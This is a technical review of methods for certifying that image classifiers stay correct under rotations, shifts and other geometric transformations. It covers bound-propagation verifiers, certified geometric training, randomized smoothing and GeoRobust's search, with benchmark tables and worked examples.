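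The comparison with piecewise-linear bounds (PWL) uses the figures that Batten and colleagues published, because Cohen and colleagues couldn't run PWL without its solver. These are the results for MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction:

| Method | Splits | Certified, of 98 digits | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWL (published, processor only) | 6° | 91 | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.14 s |
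| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 s |

With 1° splits, Super-DeepG certifies more digits than PWL in about a seventieth of the time. Batten and colleagues describe their splits as ten pieces of 3°, but these would cover only half of the range, so Cohen and colleagues' reading of 6° per piece seems right.

For rotation alone, many short splits are clearly the better choice here. Super-DeepG takes less than a hundredth of a second for each of its sixty splits, while PWL takes nearly three seconds for each of its ten. Batten and colleagues call splitting "extremely expensive", and this objection is stronger when there are several parameters, because making the pieces one-sixth as long in each of three parameters multiplies the number of splits by 216.

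### Where FGV stops improving

If splits are so cheap for FGV, it might seem that enough of them could make up for its loose bounds. Cohen and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 network released with DeepG, which had not been trained with FGV in the loop. It classifies 74 of the first 100 photographs correctly before any rotation. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, they report:

| Tool | Width of each split | Number of splits | Certified | Time per image |
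|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.40 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

The last tenfold increase in splits made FGV ten times slower but did not let it certify any more photographs. Super-DeepG proved that at least 42 of the photographs FGV could not certify are robust over the whole range.

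Loose pixel bounds can't explain much of this shortfall. Yang and colleagues measured FGV's pixel intervals for these rotations. With the splits they used for certification, the widest interval in a photograph averaged 0.00017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, about 23 times as much. The shortest splits in the table are a hundred times shorter than the ones Yang and colleagues used.

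Most of the remaining slack must therefore come from inside the network. Intervals don't record which values change together, so they can widen at every layer. If each of the CIFAR-10 network's five layers made the intervals ten times wider, an interval of width 0.00017 would grow to 17, enough to exceed the difference between two class scores.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the certification rate depends on the network. They used FGV to certify CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently, again for rotations of up to 10°. The rate was 0.04% for a network trained only on randomly transformed images and 63.2% for one that used FGV during training. FGV's pixel intervals don't depend on the network, so they can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may be a real difference in robustness, since a network that makes more mistakes under rotation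 has fewer images to certify.

With longer splits, the pixel bounds matter much more. In the earlier comparison by Balunović and colleagues, linear pixel bounds alone roughly tripled the certification rate for these rotations. The tighter network verifier that Batten and colleagues used added about 11 points for another CIFAR-10 transformation, so bounding the pixels and verifying the network both lose precision at that scale. Super-DeepG uses linear bounds for both steps, so its advantage over FGV doesn't show how much each contributes. Running a linear network verifier on FGV's boxes would separate the two effects.

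Slack inside the network doesn't fully explain why FGV stops improving, because in exact arithmetic the output intervals would keep shrinking along with the splits. Any image that the network classifies correctly at every angle with some margin would eventually be certified. In the example with five layers, splits a hundred times shorter would reduce the width of the output interval from 17 to 0.17.

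Rounding may partly explain why FGV levels off. FGV is built on the software library PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default. Near 10°, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001° apart, so the shortest splits in the table are only about two steps wide and their bounds can hardly get any tighter. But FGV also levelled off on MNIST, where it certified 70% of digits with splits of both 0.0025° and 0.00025°, while Super-DeepG certified 98%. Those splits are hundreds of steps wide, so rounding the angles seems an unlikely cause there. Cohen and colleagues report the plateau without giving a cause.

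FGV does very well on networks trained using FGV. Cohen and colleagues compared it with Super-DeepG on 10,000 test images, choosing Super-DeepG's number of splits so that both tools certified about the same share. On MNIST, FGV certified 94.2% in 0.0020 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 94.3% in 0.17 seconds. On CIFAR-10, both certified about 63% in roughly one second, FGV with 100,000 splits and Super-DeepG with 1,600.

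### A larger dataset

Cohen and colleagues also tested a network on TinyImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs in 200 classes. The network had no special training for geometric transformations and classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. For rotations of up to 5° in either direction, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the 100 images with splits of 0.02°, taking 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified 10% with splits of 0.0002° and ran out of memory with splits half as wide.

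The lead was much smaller for other transformations. For scaling of up to 2%, Super-DeepG certified 36% and FGV 35%, and for shearing of up to 2%, Super-DeepG certified 48% and FGV 47%, though Super-DeepG took about a third of the time. For rotation, 41 images that the network classified correctly have no certificate. Cohen and colleagues don't report an attack on them, so the network may be robust on some of them and fail on others at an angle within the range.

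## Training networks that can be certified

A network can resist strong attacks even when a verifier fails to certify its predictions. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared ways of training MNIST networks to resist pixel noise of up to 0.1. One method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the network's error to find damaging noise at each training step, then trains the network on the noisy images. The PGD network classified 98.97% of the test digits correctly under a strong attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten digits, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A network trained with interval bounds classified 98.27% correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 98.26%.

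### Same outputs, different bounds

The slack in a verifier's bounds depends on a network's weights as well as its outputs. Suppose a pixel value $v$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and two small networks compute the correct class's lead over its rival:

$$A = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(5v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4v), \qquad B = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$$

Pixel values are never negative, so both leads equal $0.5 + v$. They are at least 0.8, so any attack fails on both networks. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range for B's lead, 0.8 to 1.2. For A, the first ReLU lies between 1.5 and 3.5 and the second between 1.2 and 2.8, so the computed lead ranges from −0.8 to 2.8. Because this range includes negative values, the verifier can't certify A.

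Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the weights, so the 5 and the −4 do not cancel. The pixel's half-width of 0.2 grows to 1.8 in A and stays at 0.2 in B. Ordinary training does not favour B, because it depends only on the outputs. *Certified training* includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, which penalises weights like those in A.

Linear bounds would certify both networks, since they keep track of $v$. They lose precision at ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative within the enclosure. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active neurons. This may help, because the bounds lose no precision at a ReLU that outputs 0 throughout the enclosure.

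### Shifted digits and pixel noise

Balunović and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture in six ways and tried to certify each network for shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically. *Augmentation* means shifting every training image randomly by up to four pixels. DiffAI is an early form of certified training for pixel noise. The last column is 100% minus the percentages certified by DeepG and successfully attacked.

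| Training | Accuracy | Attack success | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| PGD noise | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 34.3% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| PGD noise and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
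| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% | 28.0% |

Augmentation removed most of the failures under random shifts but left half of the digits undecided. PGD noise alone gave little protection against shifts. Adding it to augmentation lowered attack success by only three points but raised the certification rate by more than 30.

Noise training helps because the enclosure contains extra images besides the correctly shifted digits. At any given shift, each pixel may lie anywhere between its two bounds, independently of the others, so the extra images resemble a correctly shifted digit with pixel noise added. Augmentation trains the network on the shifted digits themselves, and noise training makes it less sensitive to the pixel variation around them.

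Intervals achieved a useful certification rate only on the network trained with DiffAI and augmentation. However, DeepG certified fewer digits on that network than on the one trained with PGD noise and augmentation, and the DiffAI network was about a point less accurate.

### Putting the rotation into the loss

Noise training allows every pixel the same amount of change, whereas a rotation changes some pixels much more than others. Certified geometric training (CGT), by Yang and colleagues, therefore trains on the box that FGV, their fast interval verifier, computes for the transformation itself. For an image $x$ of class $c$, the loss is

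$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(g_x(\theta)),\,c\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu),\,c\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss $\ell$ at one angle $\theta$. For the second term, FGV bounds each class's score over all angles within $\nu$ of $\theta$, and $\hat f$ combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class scores between 2 and 5 and another class between 1 and 3, the loss uses 2 and 3, so it penalizes the network even if the correct class scores highest at every angle. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms.

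For the second term, CGT draws one random angle for each batch of images and uses only the interval around it, so training covers the whole range over many batches. Covering every split at every step would be ideal, but for MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction, with training intervals 0.5° wide, it would take 120 interval calculations per image. Sampling doesn't weaken the certificates, because FGV still checks every split after training.

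Training uses only the ordinary classification loss for the first 15 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and the first 30 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Then $\kappa$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 while $\nu$ grows from 0 to its final value, over 50 epochs on MNIST, 60 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet. To choose the final $\nu$, Yang and colleagues first look for a value that makes the widest pixel intervals about as wide as the noise levels common in certified training. They then reduce it if accuracy or robustness on held-out images is too low.

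They compared CGT with three other training methods, using FGV to certify all the networks:

| Training | MNIST shift ±2 pixels: clean accuracy | Certified | CIFAR-10 rotation ±10°: clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Augmentation and PGD noise | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation and interval bounds on noise | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
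| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The third method also trains on interval bounds, but for a noise box. On CIFAR-10, this box is 0.0157 wide at every pixel, while the widest pixel interval in CGT's rotation box averages 0.00085. A network trained on the noise box must therefore tolerate far larger pixel changes than these short rotation intervals produce, which probably explains most of the 18-point difference in clean accuracy. CGT adds little training time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 6.06 seconds, compared with 5.13 for augmentation alone.

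### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The next table compares CGT with the earlier approach, which trains on augmented images with PGD noise and certifies with DeepG. Each row uses separate networks trained for that transformation.

| Transformation | CGT: clean accuracy | CGT: certified with FGV | PGD noise: clean accuracy | PGD noise: certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 86% |
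| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels | 99.2% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 77% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast, brightness | 99.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% | 34% |
| MNIST, shearing, rotation and scaling (2 each), contrast, brightness | 99.1% | 96.3% | 99.2% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast, brightness | 71.3% | 42.3% | 73.2% | 43% |

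The CGT certificates cover 10,000 test images and the DeepG certificates only 100. On the same 100 images, CGT reached 65% in the first CIFAR-10 row and 49% in the third, so it equalled or beat DeepG in every row. The largest gain was for the four-part MNIST combination, where certified accuracy rose from 34% to 92.6% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training networks for certifiability and using a fast, loose verifier works better than applying a precise verifier to networks not trained that way. Their comparison changes both the network and the verifier, so it can't show how much each contributed.

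### A certified steering angle

CGT also works for networks that output a number. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a steering angle from a 66 by 200 pixel colour photograph of the road, and certified them for rotations of up to 2° in either direction. The loss has the same form as before, but its second term penalises the distance from each end of the output interval to the true angle. They trained the regular network with augmentation only, and a third network with both augmentation and dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off neurons during training.

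| Training | Ordinary mean error | Certified mean error | Average width of certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For each photograph, the verifier returns an interval containing every steering angle the network could output over the range of rotations. The certified mean error is the larger of two averages across the photographs: the average distance from the true angle to the interval's lower end, and the average distance to its upper end.

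The regular network's intervals run from −90° to 90°, so they rule out nothing. The 97.56° seems to be 90° plus the average steering angle in the test photographs, about 7.6°, and would be the same for any network with such intervals. It doesn't mean that the regular network steers 98° off course.

For the CGT network, the bound is informative. The average worst-case error is at most about 10.8°, the sum of the average ordinary error (5.36°) and the average width of the interval (5.43°), because the interval contains the prediction for the unrotated photograph. An individual photograph can have a larger error. The certified mean error of 8.05° is not quite a limit on the average worst-case error, because it uses the same end of the interval for every photograph, while the worst case may be at the lower end for one and at the upper end for another.

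Yang and colleagues stress that CGT improved ordinary accuracy as well as certifiability. The CGT network was more accurate than the regular network, which overfitted, but dropout reduced the ordinary error further. They also used intervals to certify all three networks, so a tighter verifier might give the regular and dropout networks a useful bound.

### The price in accuracy

Certified training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a wider training interval lowers it more. Yang and colleagues varied $\nu$ for two benchmarks, keeping the splits used for certification fixed:

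| Training interval | Narrowest | | Used in main results | | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing: clean accuracy | 73.5% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing: certified | 45.6% | 49.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| TinyImageNet, scaling: clean accuracy | 28.5% | 26.9% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| TinyImageNet, scaling: certified | 9.4% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

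At first, each point of lost clean accuracy brings more than a point of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the widest interval lowers both.

Certified training can lower clean accuracy much more for pixel noise. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 91.27% of photographs correctly. For noise of up to 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy, 64.41%, had a clean accuracy of 78.82%. A PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy of 72.41% under attack, but again none of the first ten images was certified. A developer who cares only about attacks would probably prefer the PGD network.

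### Tighter verifiers as an alternative

Cohen and colleagues argue that a tighter verifier makes special geometric training unnecessary. The MNIST results support this. With 1° splits, Super-DeepG reaches 98% on the PGD network, while CGT reached 94.2% with FGV. On CIFAR-10, however, Super-DeepG reaches 65%, no higher than CGT on the same number of photographs, and the PGD network's clean accuracy is nine points lower.

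Balunović and colleagues trained these PGD networks on images transformed in the same way as in the certificate, as well as on noise, although Cohen and colleagues describe the networks as having no geometric training. In the shift experiment, leaving out the noise lowered the result by 30 points, even with DeepG's linear bounds.

The results on TinyImageNet are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues used CGT to train a seven-layer network and a larger one, WideResNet. The table compares them with the network that Cohen and colleagues certified, which had no special geometric training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

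| Transformation | CGT, seven layers | CGT, WideResNet | No geometric training, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing ±2% | 27.3%, 18.7% | 35.5%, 25.7% | 59%, 48% |
| Scaling ±2% | 26.1%, 15.2% | 33.1%, 21.3% | 59%, 36% |
| Rotation ±5° | 26.0%, 13.1% | 32.2%, 17.4% | 59%, 18% |

The last column covers only 100 images, so the small lead over WideResNet for rotation could be due to chance, but the leads for shearing and scaling are too large for that. Cohen and colleagues' network may still have been trained with pixel noise, since they say only that it wasn't specialised for geometric robustness.

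Certified training does not seem to tie a network strictly to one verifier. Super-DeepG can match FGV on the CGT networks for TinyImageNet, as it did for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For shearing, it certified 19.4% of images against FGV's 18.7%, although it took 0.54 seconds per image instead of 0.17. FGV depends on these networks more than they depend on it, because it does poorly on many networks trained without it.

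Mao and colleagues report that, for pixel noise, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, because the loss becomes less smooth and harder to minimise. Plain intervals are still the most effective bounds for training, though Yang and colleagues note that their loss could use linear bounds instead. Several newer methods compute intervals only for a small box around a damaging input, which leaves out part of the noise ball. This is acceptable during training, since a sound verifier checks the finished network.

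Most of this newer work concerns pixel noise, and Cohen and colleagues' 2026 comparison still uses Yang and colleagues' 2022 networks to represent geometric training. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) combines two noise models, one limiting the change to each pixel and the other limiting the total change across the image. Although training included no geometric transformations, the method improved certified robustness to them by up to 6.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on MNIST, compared with a leading method for a single noise model. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the view that robustness to noise is the foundation for other kinds of robustness. In Balunović and colleagues' experiment with shifted digits, however, PGD noise alone added about eight points to the certification rate, while augmentation alone added more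 than 34.

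## Certificates that do not bound individual pixels

Bound propagation works through every layer of a network, and as networks grow it becomes slower and its bounds become looser. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Fischer, Baader and Vechev point out that the methods based on linear bounds did not yet scale to ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, or to ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 26 million parameters. Two other approaches treat the network as a black box, using only its outputs on chosen images, so its size affects only how long each run takes. One takes a vote over the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of an image. The other searches the range of transformation parameters for the values at which the network does worst.

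### A vote over random angles

*Randomized smoothing* turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that decides by vote. To classify an image, a program rotates it by many random angles, runs $f$ on every copy and returns the most common class. Fischer and colleagues draw the angles from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P_{\beta \sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\big(f(x \text{ rotated by } \beta) = c\big)$$

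Suppose the winning class has a vote share of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$. Suppose also that rotations combine perfectly, so that two turns of 10° give exactly the same image as one turn of 20°. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every rotation of $x$, in either direction, of up to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2.

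The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If someone rotates the image by $\gamma$ before $g$ sees it, the random angles centre on $\gamma$ instead of 0. The angles at which $f$ answers "3" are still the same, but their total probability changes. It falls the most if $f$ answers "3" at every angle below some cut-off and is wrong at every angle above it. For a vote share of $p_A$, the cut-off is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and after the rotation the share is

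$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \gamma/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\gamma < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the value of $r$ when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The argument does not depend on how $f$ works. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, worst-case arguments like this have given better certificates than the alternatives.

For example, if $\sigma = 30°$ and $f$ classifies all 200 rotated copies of a 3 as a 3, the true vote share $p_A$ might still be below 1. But if it were below 0.9772, the probability of a unanimous vote would be less than $0.9772^{200}$, or about 1%. So with 99% confidence $p_A$ is at least 0.9772, and the certified angle is $30° \times 2.0 = 60°$. If ten of the 200 copies get a different label, the certified angle drops to about 39°.

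The certificate applies only to $g$, not to $f$ on its own. With $\sigma = 30°$, about a third of the copies are rotated by more than 30°, so $f$ also has to recognise many digits rotated outside the range in question.

### Two half-pixel shifts

Real rotations don't combine perfectly, because each one interpolates between pixels. For example, shifting a row of five pixels to the right by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of itself and its left neighbour.

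| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a half-pixel shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After a second half-pixel shift | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After one whole-pixel shift instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows should be equal, but the third is blurred. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.61. Shifting the original row half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel to the left also blurs it, giving 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.

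Repeated rotation blurs an image in the same way, and rounding adds to the gap. Storing an image with 256 levels per colour changes each value by up to half a level, which can add up to a distance of 0.76 over a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

This breaks the worst-case argument. If someone submits a digit already rotated by 10°, $g$ votes on copies that have been interpolated twice, whereas for the original digit it votes on copies interpolated once. The argument holds only if both votes are over the same images with different probabilities, but here the images differ, and $f$ might label them differently.

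Some transformations do combine exactly, so the simple argument works for them unchanged. *TSS* shows that two Gaussian blurs add up to a single stronger one, and shifts by whole pixels also add up if the padding reflects the image at its edges.

### Three guarantees from Fischer and colleagues

The simplest option, which Fischer and colleagues call BaseSPT, is to ignore the gap. They tested it on networks with no special training. Their attack tried 100 random angles of up to 30° in either direction and kept the most damaging one. The vote used 1,000 copies.

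| | Accuracy under attack, network alone | Accuracy under attack, with the vote | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73% | 99% | 0.97 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 85% | 0.95 s |
| ImageNet | 56% | 76% | 5.43 s |

On ImageNet, the vote restored the network's accuracy to its level on unrotated photographs. But BaseSPT's guarantee is only *heuristic*. The formula still produces an angle even though its assumptions don't hold, so Fischer and colleagues don't count the result as a certificate.

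The second version, DistSPT, replaces $f$ inside the vote with a classifier that tolerates small pixel changes. Let $E$ be an upper bound on the distance between the twice-rotated and once-rotated images. If the inner classifier gives the same label to every image within $E$ of the once-rotated image, the extra blur can't change that label, and the worst-case argument holds again.

The inner classifier is also a vote, over copies of the image with random noise added to the pixels. The same formula gives its radius, which is a distance between images instead of an angle. On MNIST, DistSPT uses 200 angles and 200 noisy copies at each angle, so classifying one digit takes 40,000 runs of the network.

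The inner vote has to be nearly unanimous. For MNIST, $E$ is 0.55 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. At the confidence level that Fischer and colleagues use, 200 votes out of 200 give a radius of 0.56, just above $E$, while 199 give 0.52, so a single differing vote makes the inner classifier fail at that angle. For CIFAR-10, $E$ is 0.77 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Even a unanimous vote of 2,000 copies would give a radius below $E$, which probably explains why they use 10,000.

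Blurring the images and blacking out the areas near their edges is meant to keep $E$ small. This must help a lot, because the single white pixel in the example has a gap of 0.61, while the largest gap measured for a whole MNIST digit was 0.36.

They chose $E$ by measuring the gap on 1,000 training images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using interval arithmetic to cover every angle between −30° and 30°, and then adding a margin. They also ran a test on sampled images to show, with 99.9% confidence, that $E$ is large enough for at least 99% of images from the same source. The guarantee is therefore *distributional*, meaning that it holds for most images like the ones tested but may not hold for a particular image.

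On MNIST, DistSPT reached 97% certified accuracy in 2.55 seconds per digit. At least three quarters of the certified angles were above 38°, so they covered the whole range.

Bounding the gap over every angle was too slow for ImageNet's large photographs, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest gap at ten random angles. They acknowledge that the certificate then holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random. They reuse this value of $E$ for Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset, so the same limitation applies there.

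In their introduction, Fischer and colleagues report a provable accuracy of 73% on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. But a quarter of the certified angles are 12.15° or less. If the certified angles cover only the correctly classified photographs, at most about 55% of all photographs are certified for the whole range. On full ImageNet, the provable accuracy is 23%, and at least three quarters of the certified angles are below 30°.

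### Working back to the original image

A deployed program may receive an image that someone has already rotated, without ever seeing the original. With pixel noise, if the received image is within a distance $r$ of the original, a certificate of radius $r$ around the received image also covers the original. With rotation, turning the received image back doesn't recover the original, so a certificate for rotations of the received image may not cover the original.

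Fischer and colleagues' third version, IndivSPT, gives an individual guarantee for the image received. It computes an interval for every pixel of the unknown original, and these intervals contain every image that could have produced the received one. It then bounds the gap over this set.

Their worked example uses pixel (5, 1) again, for a rotation between 23° and 26°. The source point then lies between 4.06 and 4.21 horizontally and between 2.85 and 3.11 vertically, on the grid whose pixel centres are at odd coordinates. This box touches two interpolation regions, and the original pixel at (3, 3) is a corner of both.

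In the upper region, pixel (3, 3) has a weight of at least 0.37, so the other three corners can contribute at most 0.63, even if they are all white. The received value is about 0.90, so pixel (3, 3) must contribute at least 0.27. Its value is therefore at least $0.27/0.37$, or 0.73. The lower region gives a minimum of 0.72. IndivSPT then adds the constraints from the other received pixels and bounds the original value between 0.73 and 1.

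The program does this for every pixel, then repeats the calculation using the new intervals for the neighbouring pixels instead of 0 to 1. It also splits the range of angles into pieces and drops any piece that leaves some pixel with no possible value, because no rotation in that piece could have produced the received image.

For MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, $g$ classified 98% of attacked digits correctly. For 76% of those, IndivSPT certified that the original would have received the same label. Bounding the gap took about one second per digit, and the votes took another 45 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel, $g$ classified 71% of attacked digits correctly, and IndivSPT certified 88% of those. Bounding the gap took 58 seconds because IndivSPT could drop fewer pieces of the range. Interval arithmetic loses much precision in the backward step, and Fischer and colleagues report certified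 results of this kind only for MNIST.

### Many small balls along the curve

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing) avoids the composition problem because it never rotates an image twice. For rotation, it takes its vote only over copies of the image with added pixel noise. It places many small noise balls along the curve of rotated images and checks that they leave no gaps, because a single ball around the original digit would have to be too large to be useful, as the first section showed.

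The program rotates the original image to $N$ evenly spaced angles and takes a vote over noisy copies at each one. Each vote gives a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer can't change. Let $R$ be the smallest of these radii, and let $M$ be an upper limit on how far the image, rotated to any angle in the range, can be from the nearest of the $N$ images. If every vote picks the correct class and $M < R$, every rotated image is within $R$ of one that was classified correctly, so the smoothed classifier is correct at every angle in the range.

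To compute $M$, *TSS* divides the interval between two neighbouring angles with $n$ finer ones. At each finer angle, it measures the squared distance from the rotated image to the images at the interval's ends. It also derives a Lipschitz constant $L$ from the image, which limits how fast this squared distance can change with the angle. Between two finer angles that are $h$ apart, the squared distance can't exceed the average of its values at those two angles by more than $Lh/2$. The paper's formula adds $Lh$ instead, which is looser but still safe.

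The finer angles take little computation because they require only rotating the image, not running the network. For CIFAR-10, with 556 angles for the votes and 200 finer angles in each interval, computing $M$ took less than two seconds on average with ten parallel processes. Without the second level, the same precision would require votes at about 111,000 angles. $M$ also doesn't depend on the network, so the same value can be used for any number of networks.

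The ImageNet test used 500 photographs, rotations of up to 30° in either direction and up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified over the whole range on 30.4% of the photographs. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph, is about one grey level per value. The $N$ angles therefore have to be very close together, and certifying one photograph took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

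The paper allows each certificate at most a 0.1% probability of being wrong. This risk doesn't add up over the hundreds of votes per image. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some angle, the true radius of the nearest ball must be $M$ or less, so a false certificate would require the vote for that ball to overestimate its radius, whatever happens in the other votes. *TSS* stops each vote early once the radius is clearly large enough. Checking a vote repeatedly gives it more chances to overestimate, so the confidence bound has to allow for this.

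The smoothed classifier pays for its certificates with lower accuracy on unrotated photographs. More noise enlarges the balls but makes the photographs harder to recognise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy without rotation | 55.6% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet, certified for ±30° | 9.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |

An ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of the same photographs when they were not rotated. Under the paper's strongest attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 37.0% and the smoothed classifier's was 37.8%. So on ImageNet, smoothing provided a proof but barely improved measured robustness to rotation.

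The gain on CIFAR-10 was much larger. For rotations of up to 30°, accuracy under attack rose from 21.4% to 69.4%, with 63.6% certified, though some of the gain came from training on augmented images. For rotations of up to 10°, *TSS* certified 70.6%, while the deterministic tools certified 65% on other networks.

*TSS* also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because padding at the corners would cause sudden jumps in pixel values. The certificate applies to a system that blackens the same area. It also requires the unrotated original, so it suits testing on known images better than checking an image that is already rotated.

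### Searching for the worst transformation

GeoRobust, the tool from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, works on the original network without any votes. It looks for the transformation at which the correct class has the smallest lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the smallest lead in the whole range is above 0, the network classifies the image correctly under every transformation in that range.

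The search starts with the range of parameters as a single box and runs the network at its centre. It then repeatedly picks boxes to cut into thirds, choosing those that have a small lead at the centre or are still large enough to contain a much smaller one. Every round cuts at least one of the largest boxes, so the search eventually comes close to every point. GeoRobust also runs many centres through the network at once on a graphics card.

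When the search stops, GeoRobust estimates a lower limit on the smallest lead:

$$\ell^* = \ell(c) - \hat K\,\bar\sigma$$

Here $\ell(c)$ is the smallest lead found, which occurs at the centre $c$ of some box, and $\bar\sigma$ is half the sum of that box's side lengths. $\hat K$ is the steepest slope observed between tested points. If $\ell^*$ is above 0, GeoRobust reports the image as verified.

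This result is sound only if the box around $c$ contains the true minimum and $\hat K$ is at least as large as the steepest slope in that box. But observed slopes can only underestimate the steepest one. Suppose the range is −30° to 30° and the search has tested three angles:

| Angle | −20° | 0° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct class | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The steepest observed slope is 0.4 over 20°, or 0.02 per degree. The smallest observed lead is at −20°, in a box that extends 10° to each side, so the estimated limit is $2.6 - 0.2 = 2.4$, and the image counts as verified. But the lead might drop to −0.5 at 14°, where the network would misclassify the image, and recover within 2° on either side. The sides of that dip would slope at about 1.7 per degree, more than 80 times the estimate. A longer search might find the dip, but without a valid constant the program can't determine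 when it has searched long enough.

DeepG's search for the worst violation of a line is very similar, and it is sound because it uses a proven constant. DeepG needs a constant only for the pixel function, which a short formula provides, whereas GeoRobust needs one for the pixel function and the network together. Computing the smallest valid constant for a network is NP-hard. Any larger constant would also be sound, and multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives one, but for a deep network it is usually far too large to be useful.

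The paper checks GeoRobust's results against a grid search, which it treats as the ground truth. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks released with *TSS*, the two agree exactly in every test. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, both put the share of robust images at 74.8%. But the grid search gives only an upper limit on that share, because it can miss failures between grid points. GeoRobust could therefore match it and still have certified some images by mistake. The paper also reports that the estimated lower limit changes whenever the search finds a steeper slope, so the earlier limits used too small a constant.

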